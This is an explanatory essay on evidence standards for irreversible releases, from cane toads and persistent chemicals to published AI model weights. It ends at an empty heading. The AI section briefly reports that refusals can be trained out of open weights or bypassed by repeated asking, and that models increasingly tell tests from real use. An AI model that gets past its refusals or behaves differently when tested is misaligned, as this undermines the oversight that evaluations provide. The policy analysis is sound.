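# Setting evidence standards for releases that cannot be undone: invasive species, persistent chemicals, gene drives and AI model weights

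## Why proof of harm can arrive too late

A release is irreversible if nobody can feasibly recall or remove what was released. Examples can include an animal introduced to a new country, a chemical that hardly breaks down, and a computer file that thousands of strangers have copied. Regulators and developers decide on these releases using evidence standards, which are rules about what someone must show before a release goes ahead, or before an authority may stop it. Many safety rules restrict something only after it has caused harm. This approach can fail badly when a release is irreversible, as it did with the cane toad in Australia.

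### The cane toad in Queensland

In the early 1930s, native beetle grubs were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane. Arthur Bell, a scientist at the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, heard at a 1932 conference in Puerto Rico that a large American toad was controlling beetles there. In 1935 his colleague Reginald Mungomery travelled to Hawaii, which already had the toads, and caught 102 of them, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. All but one survived the voyage. They bred in an enclosure near Gordonvale, and on 19 August the Bureau released 2,400 toads in the surrounding district.

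This was a respectable project by the standards of the day. *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, in The Conversation, lists international scientific reviewers, the national science body, the Queensland premier and the prime minister among its supporters. The toads also seemed likely to replace pesticides such as arsenic. Mungomery knew that biological control in general could be dangerous. *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2014) quotes his 1934 warning that a false step in biological control could upset "the whole biological balance".

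*Toad Army Lands* (Miller, 2012), a collection of newspaper reports from the time for the State Library of Queensland, includes one from a cane growers' conference. It described the proposal to introduce the cane toad as worth serious consideration because there was "no evidence to show that its presence here would prove harmful". That was true, but according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the Bureau had not studied the toad's effect on the environment or established whether it would eat the cane beetles.

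There was a known reason to doubt the second point. The Puerto Rican beetle returned to the soil every morning, within reach of a toad, whereas Queensland's greyback beetle spent about a fortnight in the trees between emerging and laying its eggs. The scientists knew that beetles fly, although a popular story says they forgot. *Debunking myths about cane toad impact*, by Cane Toads in Oz, explains that they hoped the toads would catch the beetles on the ground at egg-laying. Whether the beetles stayed there long enough was to be tested after the release, through what a Rockhampton newspaper reprinted by Miller called "further observation when the toad has established itself in numbers".

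The worst gap concerned the cane toad's toxins, which differ from those of native frogs. Many Australian predators had evolved without similar toxins in their prey. A feeding trial with a few captive native predators would probably have revealed the danger. The Agriculture Department did later cage toads with hens, and reported that poultry were safe.

Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned publicly that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit, and late in 1935 he persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. Cane growers protested, the Queensland government supported them, and Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban in 1936. Thousands of young toads were already in the wild when the ban began, so even a permanent ban would have prevented only new releases.

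The toads have since spread more than 2,000 kilometres west of Gordonvale. The first survey of their effect on native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the release. According to the Australian Government's *Threat abatement plan for the biological effects, including lethal toxic ingestion* (2011), toad poisoning has caused local extinctions of the northern quoll, a small marsupial predator, but the toads are not known to have wiped out any entire species. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant rise in sugar production after the toads arrived, and suggested that the toads may have helped the beetles by killing beetle-eating ants and lizards.

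Attempts to remove the toads have also failed. Between 1986 and 2009 the Australian Government spent about A$11 million looking for a way to control them over large areas, without success, and its 2011 plan concluded that containing or eradicating them nationally was not possible at the time. DBCA, Western Australia's conservation department, reports that organised hunts can eliminate small populations well ahead of the main front. Hunts can no longer do this once toads fill a region. Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) describes a study of the Pilbara, a vast dry region that the toads could reach by 2041. Removing them after they had settled there would be "virtually impossible" and cost billions of dollars, while fencing off the water they need on the way would cost comparatively little.

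The best evidence of what toads would do in Queensland came from releasing them there. For some hazards, the release that produces the evidence cannot be undone, and the harm may stay hidden for decades. The Queensland case doesn't show how often such releases go wrong, because people remember it because it did. Toads taken to Egypt in 1937, for example, failed to establish themselves. A decade before the Queensland release, an Argentinian moth had brought Australia's prickly pear cactus under control. That release could not have been undone either, and its success was one reason people were confident about releasing toads in 1935.

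### A vocabulary for the decision

Suppose someone picks wild mushrooms and wants to cook them for the family. The *default* is what happens if nobody proves anything. One family might cook the mushrooms unless someone gives a good reason not to, while another might cook them only if someone gives a good reason to. The *burden of proof* is the duty to give that reason, which falls on the worried relative in the first family and on the picker in the second. The *evidence threshold* is how much evidence, and of what kind, the family requires before it departs from the default. It might require a glance at a field guide, or the word of an expert who has examined every mushroom. Throwing away edible mushrooms is a *false alarm*, and serving a poisonous one is a *miss*.

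A *demonstrated-harm standard* allows a restriction only after actual harm. This is plainly a bad rule for mushrooms, since the family would have to eat some first and discard the rest only if somebody fell ill. The family instead uses *stand-in evidence*, such as the gills or the colour of the spores, which it can check before eating and accept in place of an actual poisoning.

Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. A family that demands more proof of safety will serve fewer poisonous mushrooms but throw away more good ones. Only evidence that better distinguishes poisonous mushrooms from good ones can reduce both errors. In Queensland, once the authorities had agreed to import the toads, the default favoured release and the burden of proving harm fell on Froggatt. He had to rely on a forecast, because the harm he feared had not happened yet.

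### The precautionary principle

The best-known legal response to this problem is the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and finds versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. The most familiar is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

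Under this weak reading of the principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The reading is narrower than the principle's reputation suggests, because it leaves open who must prove what, how much evidence of a threat is needed, and which measures are worth their cost. It could have been used to defend the federal ban of 1935 against the objection that nobody had proved any harm, but it would not have required anyone to impose the ban.

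The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a release until the releaser has shown that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) came close to this when it advised that activities should not go ahead while their possible ill effects are poorly understood. A group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wrote that "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public" should carry the burden of proof. The legal scholar Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines the principle more carefully. When an activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment, regulation is presumed to apply, even if scientists cannot yet describe the threat fully, and the proponent must overcome that presumption, as already happens in American drug approval.

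The standard objection to the strong reading is now Sunstein's. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. In Queensland, for example, keeping the toads out meant more grubs and probably more arsenic on the fields. A rule against creating risk therefore forbids every option and, as Sunstein puts it, "leads in no direction at all". He argues that people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss from the status quo more keenly than a forgone benefit, and they tend to assume that nature left alone is benign.

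Sachs answers that the strong principle requires the proponent to do the research and make the case, not to eliminate all risk. A legislature could let the proponent win by proving that the benefits outweigh the costs. He accepts that the principle should not govern every risk, and recommends it where nobody can say how bad the harm might be or how often it would occur. This seems a good reply, though an incomplete one. Sunstein's argument is very strong against a ban on risk but much weaker against a rule about who must supply the evidence. However, shifting the burden does not settle how much proof is enough, and a threshold that no applicant could meet would bring the paralysis back.

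Refusing an irreversible release also keeps the choice open, whereas approving it does not. If the Bureau had refused, it could still have approved the release in 1936, after a year of cage trials. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open the value of waiting. That gain has to be weighed against the losses that waiting causes, some of which are also permanent, as when patients die before a drug that would have saved them is approved.

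### Four kinds of release

Introduced species are the oldest kind of release that cannot be undone. Most animals and plants that people carry to a new place do not become pests, but one that does will breed and spread without further help. The size of the first release is therefore a poor guide to the size of the eventual problem.

Persistent chemicals break down slowly, though they do not reproduce. Chemists usually express persistence as a half-life, the time in which half of a substance breaks down. If a chemical has a half-life of ten years, a quarter of the original amount remains after twenty years and about a thousandth after a century. Ending production stops new supply but does not remove what is already in soil, water and bodies. Sachs notes that carcinogens once thought to be safely contained in consumer products are now in the blood and tissues of virtually all Americans.

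A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an organism's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene copy passes to half on average, so a drive can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. In the ideal case, every carrier passes the drive to all its offspring, mating is random, and the drive doesn't reduce its carriers' survival or reproduction. The share of gene copies without the drive is then squared each generation, falling from 0.99 to about 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92. A drive that starts at 1 percent of gene copies passes 99 percent in nine generations. Real drives are less efficient, but researchers have built them in mosquitoes that carry malaria, and the hope of suppressing the disease depends on this same ability to spread.

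The weights of an AI model are numbers, often many billions of them. The model behind a chatbot turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into an answer. The developer sets the weights by training, an expensive process that adjusts them little by little until the answers improve. The trained weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model.

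When a developer offers a model over the internet, the files stay on machines the developer controls. Users send in text and receive text back. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download. People can then run the model where the developer cannot see it, and can train it further, including to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a serious danger, it can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but the other copies keep working. Unlike invasive species, weights spread only when somebody copies them, but copying costs little and is exact. In 2026, people still disagreed about what evidence should come before publishing a model's weights.

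### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

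They mean this for general-purpose AI as a whole, including models that never leave their developers' servers. For those models, waiting leaves some chance to correct mistakes, because a developer that learns of a danger can still change or withdraw the product. Publishing the weights removes most of that chance, so missing a danger does more harm. The other half of the dilemma remains, because a premature rule can also last a long time and may not improve safety.

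Dependable testing before release would ease the problem, but Bengio and colleagues report that tests have become less reliable. AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They did this without waiting for proof that such help had occurred.

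## Checking whether a release can be undone and when its harm would show

Anyone deciding on a release can start with four questions. Does the thing copy itself, or do people copy it? Does it spread faster than anyone detects it? What would removal cost? How long would harm take to become visible? The answers have to be read together, because the dangerous releases are those whose harm shows only after removal has become too expensive. A weed that takes fifty years to become a nuisance is a small problem if a crew can still pull it all up then. A chemical that lasts a century is less worrying if its effects show within a month, when factories have emitted little of it.

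### How long a plant can look harmless

The delay is convenient to measure in plants because nurseries, gardens and herbaria (collections of dried specimens) keep dated records. The German ecologist Ingo Kowarik studied foreign trees and shrubs in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin. He compared the year people first planted each species with the year botanists first recorded it growing wild, and could date the start of spread for 184 of 210 species. In *Pathways in Plant Invasions*, Kowarik and von der Lippe report an average delay of 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs, but call the delay "exceedingly variable". *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation* (Brändle and Brandl, 2012) lists delays for 53 of the species, from 29 years for the black cherry to 415 for the peach. Only three of these species escaped within fifty years.

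These averages cover only plants that escaped. A tree that has grown in parks since 1800 without escaping is left out because it has no delay to measure, and it may never escape.

Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, suspected that record-keeping had inflated such lag times, since decades can pass between published lists of a region's wild plants. He used records from an arboretum near Honolulu where Harold Lyon had planted hundreds of foreign species from 1919 onwards. Lyon and his grounds manager searched the valley for escaped seedlings and reported on them every year until 1950. Of the species planted there, 23 later became pests. The woody ones took 14 years on average to start spreading, and the two herbs took five. None started later than 22 years after planting, although the records cover 89 years. Hawaii's climate and the planting site, which lay beside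 recovering forest, may explain part of the difference from Brandenburg. The yearly searches probably shortened the recorded delay too, since a lag can look longer when people rarely check for escaped plants.

Other researchers measure a later delay, from a plant's first wild record to the point where its records begin to accelerate. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, examined 5,711 cases, each one species in one region, and corrected for uneven collecting. They found a lag in 35 percent of cases, fewer than the literature had suggested, with an average length of about 40 years. The longest was for the sycamore maple in Britain, which was first recorded in 1613 but whose records didn't begin to accelerate for another 320 years. Larkin (2011), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, found lags in 77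 percent of 257 datasets, with a mean of 47 years. He started with plants that experts already considered invasive or potentially so, which may partly explain the higher share.

Neither study lets a regulator predict the delay for a particular plant. Larkin found that growth form, dispersal, habitat and other traits explained little of the variation in delay. Robeck and colleagues followed 1,292 species that had settled in more than one region, and 58 percent of them lagged in some regions but not in others. Twenty years without spreading in a new country is therefore weak evidence that a plant is safe. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) reports a somewhat reassuring result from more than 130 years of New Zealand nursery catalogues. The ornamental plants that went on to invade natural areas had escaped sooner than the other ornamentals that settled in the wild.

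The delay also appears in national data. *Globalization burdens future generations with biological invasions* (2010), a press release, describes a study by Franz Essl and colleagues of 28 European countries. They counted each country's established alien species in ten groups, including plants, fungi, birds and fish, and compared the counts with population density, income per head and the share of exports in the economy. The counts matched the population and economic figures for 1900 better than those for 2000, even though most of the introductions happened after 1950. The researchers called this an "invasion debt", meaning that trade has already brought in species that have yet to spread. The evidence is a correlation, so it cannot identify which species will spread, and the match with 1900 was weaker for birds and insects, which disperse well. Canelles, Roura-Pascual and colleagues (2025)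 found that national policies in the European Union and the United Kingdom have since slowed new invasions, but that past levels of invasion were still the best predictor of new ones.

### What removal costs as the area grows

Larkin points out that, because of lags, eradication is easiest while nobody can yet tell whether the plant is a threat. Data from California show how quickly that opportunity shrinks. Between 1972 and 2000, the state's agriculture department tried to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species. In a chapter of *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn sorted these infestations by the area over which the weed was scattered when the work began. An infestation counted as eradicated after three years in a row without a plant.

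| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Mean work hours, eradicated | Mean work hours, under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn put the direct cost at $96 per work hour. At that rate, a successful removal in the smallest size class cost about $6,000, while the four largest infestations had cost about $4 million each on average and still remained. Some of the unfinished projects may have succeeded after 2000, but the three successes above 100 hectares make the method look more effective than it is, because crews had to treat less than one hectare in each case. Spending can greatly shrink a large infestation without eradicating it. A 45-year campaign in the Carolinas against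 witchweed, a parasitic plant, cost more than $250 million and reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28.

If an infestation covers an area A, grows by a constant share g each year, and becomes too large to remove at an area L, the time left to remove it is T = ln(L/A) / ln(1 + g). A weed that covers 1 hectare and grows 20 percent a year reaches a removal limit of 1,000 hectares in about 38 years, so if nobody recognises the threat for 40 years, it can no longer be removed. A bigger budget that raised the limit tenfold, to 10,000 hectares, would add only about 13 years. Real infestations grow less evenly than this, but for any hazard that multiplies, the time left rises only with the logarithm of the limit. A gene drive in mosquitoes, which breed many times a year, could leave far less time.

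Better techniques can extend the limit of what can be eradicated. Veitch and Clout list the standard conditions for eradicating a population, including that the method must put the whole population at risk, removal must outpace breeding and no newcomers can arrive. These conditions are easier to meet on isolated islands. By about 2001, New Zealand crews were clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the islands where they had first succeeded some forty years earlier. Reversing an invasion may still leave permanent harm, since clearing an island of rats will not bring back a bird species they have already wiped out.

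### How a persistent chemical builds up

Chemicals do not breed, so the amount in the environment can never exceed what people have emitted. How much of it accumulates depends on the half-life. Suppose factories emit E tonnes a year of a chemical with a half-life of h years. A stock of S tonnes loses S × ln 2 / h tonnes a year, where ln 2 is about 0.69. While emissions exceed this loss, the stock grows. It stops growing when the two are equal, which gives

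S = E × h / ln 2.

With emissions of 100 tonnes a year and a half-life of 10 days (0.027 years), the stock of a chemical levels off at about 4 tonnes. It reaches that level within weeks and disappears about as quickly once emissions stop. With a half-life of 10 years, the same emissions lead to a final stock of about 1,440 tonnes, 360 times as much, but this takes decades to build up. After t years of constant emissions, the stock has reached a share of 1 − 2^(−t/h) of its final level, where h is the half-life in years. After 20 years, that share is three quarters, or about 1,080 tonnes. If emissions then stop, about 540 tonnes remain after another ten years and 270 after twenty.

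Because the stock builds up slowly, harm may not appear for years, and because it also declines slowly, the harm can continue long after emissions stop. Suppose this chemical starts to injure wildlife when the stock passes 700 tonnes, in the tenth year. If it takes another ten years to prove the injury and shut the factories, the stock will have reached 1,080 tonnes, and it will stay above 700 for six years after they close. For the chemical with the 10-day half-life, a regulator could wait for proof of harm, stop the emissions and see the stock almost vanish within a season. This difference is why some chemical laws treat persistence itself as a ground for concern.

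The formula assumes a single half-life and an evenly mixed environment, but chemicals last longer in cold sediment than in warm, sunlit water, and some break down into other persistent substances. Physical removal is sometimes possible, as when a waterworks filters its supply. Once a chemical has dispersed through the ocean or the atmosphere, removal is hopeless, and the only remedy is to stop emitting it and wait for levels to fall.

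### The ozone layer

Governments faced this kind of build-up with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight there would split them and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

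The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third, the first sign of what became known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine had been published. The protocol required a cut of about half in CFC production.

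Governments therefore acted twice on partial evidence. The first time they had only a mechanism, and the second time they also had an observed loss of ozone whose cause was still disputed. The 1974 forecast was right about the chemistry but did not include a hole over Antarctica, where reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds speed up ozone destruction, so it would have been a mistake to wait for the harm to appear in the form predicted.

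The stock formula also explains why the first cut was too small. One of the main CFCs, CFC-12, has an atmospheric half-life of about 70 years. After 30 years of constant emissions, its stock would be about a quarter of the way to its final level. Halving emissions then would halve that final level, but the stock would still be below it and would keep rising. Emissions would have to fall by about three quarters to hold the stock steady. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production. If they keep to the treaty, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after the warning.

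CFCs were an unusually favourable case, since few companies made them and substitutes arrived fairly quickly. Even so, acting early only shortened the damage. Had governments waited to act until the cause of the ozone hole was beyond dispute, more CFCs would have built up in the atmosphere and the ozone layer would have recovered later.

### Why published weights stay published

AI model weights do not decay, and copying them takes no longer than a download. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copying.

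Recalling an AI model fails if even one copy survives, because the model can spread again from that copy, just as a weed can spread again from one missed plant. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and each is 99 percent likely to delete it when asked. On average, about ten copies would survive, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 23,000. Mirror sites, which host duplicates of popular files, make the number of copies larger and harder to know.

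The developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The refusals trained into a model remain in the released weights, but they can be weak even before anyone removes them. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

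Supporters of open weights accept much of this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement bearing the names of 25 organisations including Meta and Microsoft, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find and fix faults, and that closed models can be breached too. This approach repairs the harm without undoing the release, which may work well for software flaws that defenders can patch. The statement also favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". These could govern the next release but would come too late to withdraw the model that had done the harm.

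The first of two counterpoints is that large models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory to run, or 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model privately is therefore expensive, even though its files fit on a portable disk and are cheap to copy. This limits casual users and gives companies that rent out computing power some ability to turn customers away. But hardware is a weak barrier to anyone with modest funds. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network costs about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

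Age also offsets some of the risk from a published model. Newer models overtake it, often within months, so it adds less and less to what people could do anyway. Defenders may also have fixed the flaws it could exploit. But the old model loses none of its ability. If it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2036, on cheaper hardware and perhaps with better tools built around it. Ageing therefore reduces the risk where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, but does so much less where the danger stays the same.

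It is hard to say how soon misuse of a model would become visible. A damaging cyberattack might be obvious within hours, yet investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, because it ran on a private machine. No one collects records of private model use the way herbaria collect plant specimens.

### The cases side by side

| Question | Introduced species | Persistent chemicals | Published weights |
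|---|---|---|---|
| Does it copy itself or get copied? | Breeds without help | No; the stock grows only through emissions | People copy it exactly, at little cost |
| Does it spread faster than anyone detects it? | Often, since early populations are small and look harmless | It can, though instruments can measure the stock if someone looks | Copies can spread within days, and private use is invisible |
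| What does removal cost? | About $6,000 for a small weed patch; millions of dollars, without success, above 1,000 hectares | Little once a chemical has dispersed, but only because nothing works except waiting | No known method finds every copy |
| How long before harm is visible? | Years to centuries | Often decades; 11 years from warning to ozone hole for CFCs | Hours to never, depending on the misuse |

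Irreversibility is a matter of degree for every kind of release covered here. A weed that can be removed from one hectare is practically permanent once it covers a thousand, and a rat population that could not be removed in 1960 may have been removable by 2001. Half of a chemical stock will be gone in ten days or in ten years, depending on the substance. A developer can probably recover model weights lent to three laboratories under contract, but not weights posted on a public site. A regulator therefore learns more by estimating the date when removal stops being affordable and the date when somebody would notice the harm than by asking whether a release is reversible. The first date may be decades away for a weed, but for weights on a public site it is likely to fall within days of publication, before most forms of misuse could come to light.

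## Deciding who has to prove what

If removal would become unaffordable before anyone noticed the harm, the evidence has to come before the release. Someone must gather and pay for it, and the default rule determines whether the release is allowed until they do. Governments have made these choices many times for imported species and industrial chemicals, and some chose opposite defaults for almost the same problem.

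### Prohibited and permitted lists

A country can control imports of living things with a prohibited list, which names the species nobody may bring in, or with a permitted list, which names the only species anyone may bring in. Either list keeps out a well-known pest, but only the permitted list keeps out a species that nobody has assessed.

The United States uses a prohibited list for animals. Under the Lacey Act of 1900, the Fish and Wildlife Service can list a species as "injurious". Importing a listed species without a permit can lead to six months in prison, according to the Service's *What Are Injurious Wildlife*. To list a species, the Service must go through a federal rulemaking, publishing its reasons and inviting comments. Until a species is listed, the act doesn't prohibit importing it, though laws on disease or endangered species may. Burmese pythons were already breeding in the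 Everglades when Florida's water managers asked for a listing in 2006, and the Service did not list them until 2012.

American law once had the opposite default for mammals and birds. Anyone importing a foreign wild species needed a permit, even if nobody had shown the species to be harmful. This requirement disappeared in 1948, when Congress added rules on humane shipping. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious list curbs spread of harmful wildlife and diseases they can transmit* calls this "likely an inadvertent deletion", so the burden of proof seems to have moved from the importer to the government by mistake.

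An agency with a prohibited list can still act before any harm occurs in its own country. In 2016 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used an interim rule, described in its *Injurious Species*, to list 201 salamander species at once. It wanted to keep out a fungus that was killing salamanders in Europe but nobody had found in the United States.

The European Union also uses a list of banned species. Its *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014) is aimed at species whose damage in the affected countries is "so significant" that it justifies measures across the whole Union. Officials must assess the risk before they can propose a species, and they may propose one that has not yet reached Europe. Nobody may import, keep, breed, sell or release a listed species without special permission. An unlisted species faces none of these restrictions unless national law adds some. According to neobiota.lu,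 a Luxembourg site on alien species, the list began with 37 species in 2016 and grew to 114 when the 2025 update added 26. The European Commission had estimated that 10 to 15 percent of Europe's roughly 12,000 alien species were invasive, which would be at least 1,200. The list covers fewer than a tenth of those, though it was only meant for species that justify action by the whole Union.

Before 1996, Australian officials checked proposed plant imports against a list of known weeds and disease carriers. A government review that year concluded that this did too little to keep out new weeds, and recommended a permitted list instead. Since 1998, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) system*, a plant species that is not on the permitted list may not enter. The department adds a species only after an assessment that scores its traits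 and history shows a low potential to become a weed.

The switch applied only to plant species new to Australia. Species already growing there stayed on the permitted list unless the authorities were officially trying to control them, because trade rules make it hard for a country to bar imports of a plant that it doesn't control at home. Plants can take a long time to spread, so some of the exempted species will probably become weeds.

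New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 covers animals and microbes as well as plants. Any species that was not in the country just before 29 July 1998 counts as a new organism, and nobody may import or release it without approval from a national authority. The authority must refuse if the organism is likely to displace native species significantly or seriously damage natural habitats. Otherwise it weighs benefits against harms, and it must consider how easily people could eradicate the organism if it settled where it was not wanted. The authority has approved some new organisms, including eleven species of dung beetle in 2011, which farmers wanted for clearing manure. Under a law like this, the sugar bureau in Queensland would have had to find out, before releasing its toads, what they ate and what their poison did to native predators.

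### America's chemicals law of 1976

The United States allowed the release of industrial chemicals by default. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. Congress had banned one group, the PCBs, but the rest could stay in commerce, and the act set no deadline for reviewing them. Bergeson and Engler (2026) argue in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that the lack of a clear mandate to evaluate these chemicals hampered the law from the start.

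In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2009) told a House committee on behalf of the GAO, Congress's audit office, that EPA had to meet several conditions before it could require a company to test a chemical. It had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and a substantial amount reached people or the environment. Then it had to issue a formal rule, which took between two and ten years.

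The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, calls this a "Catch-22" because an agency without data has trouble showing that a chemical may be risky. EPA could also order tests based on large quantities and exposure, without any evidence of toxicity, but it still needed exposure figures and years of work. In three decades it ordered tests on about 200 chemicals, roughly one for every 300 on the market at the start.

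A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it and hand over any test results it had. It did not have to run tests, and only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the results might give EPA a reason to object. EPA filled the gap by using models to compare each new molecule with similar ones already tested. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that EPA believed, based on limited checks, that its models produced more false alarms than misses. But EDF cites dichloroacetyl chloride, which proved about a thousand times as toxic to aquatic life as the model had predicted.

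### The asbestos ruling

To restrict a chemical already on the market, EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", a term TSCA did not define. The agency concluded that this required an extensive comparison of costs and benefits. It also had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and support its decision with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than American courts apply to most regulations.

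Asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals once used in insulation and brake linings, can cause lung cancer when inhaled. EPA spent ten years on the problem and reviewed more than 100 studies before it issued a rule in 1989 to phase out almost all asbestos products. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

The judges objected that EPA had compared a complete ban only with no new regulation, though they did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous. TSCA listed milder measures, such as warning labels, and EPA had to show that none of them would be adequate before it could impose a ban. EPA had not calculated the risks under those measures because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, but the court said that TSCA was not "a zero-risk statute".

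The court also criticised EPA's arithmetic. EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life. But it had counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, and asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure. A twenty-year-old starting work at the time would have remained at risk for more than thirty years after that period ended. The court was right that EPA could not leave most of the benefit out of its calculation and then use the uncounted benefit to justify any cost.

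It also wanted EPA to discount future benefits from the date of injury, not the date of exposure. At 3 percent a year, a death avoided in thirty years counts for about 0.41 of a death avoided now. Each of these demands is defensible, but together they are hardest to meet for slow-acting hazards, because most of the people a ban would save would otherwise fall ill decades from now.

Rothschild (2024), who aims to debunk myths about the asbestos rule, also describes political delay and interference by the White House budget office. Whatever the causes, restrictions were rare. Stephenson reported in 2009 that EPA had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976, and none since the ruling.

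### The 2016 amendment and the European rule

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016. It dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. EPA now considers cost only when it chooses a restriction. It can also order tests without a long rulemaking. Under the old law, a company could start producing a new chemical if EPA stayed silent for 90 days. Now EPA must make a finding on every new chemical before production can start. If the agency has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that limits or forbids production while the data are missing.

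For existing chemicals, EPA must now work through a list of priorities, but it still carries the burden of proof. In 2024 it restricted methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes had killed more than 80 Americans since 1980, many of them while stripping paint. Despite these deaths, the Fifth Circuit overturned that rule too on 15 September 2026, along with EPA's finding of unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found EPA's analysis unsupported by substantial evidence.

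An agency can also fail the same test when it declines to regulate. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, a law firm's summary, describes a case in which another appeals court sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

The European Union put the burden of proof on companies. Its chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide data on its properties and hazards. Larger tonnages require more data. Existing chemicals had to be registered too, by deadlines that ran from 2010 to 2018. For a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, regulators can forbid every use they have not authorised. As Stephenson explains, a company that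 wants authorisation must show either that it can adequately control the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

The rule does less than its heading suggests. A company can register a substance even if its data are worrying, and the European Chemicals Agency examines only some of the files in depth. German federal agencies reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they had checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. To restrict a registered substance, authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk themselves. Five governments are trying to do this with a proposed EU-wide restriction on PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals.

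### What the makers of PFOA knew

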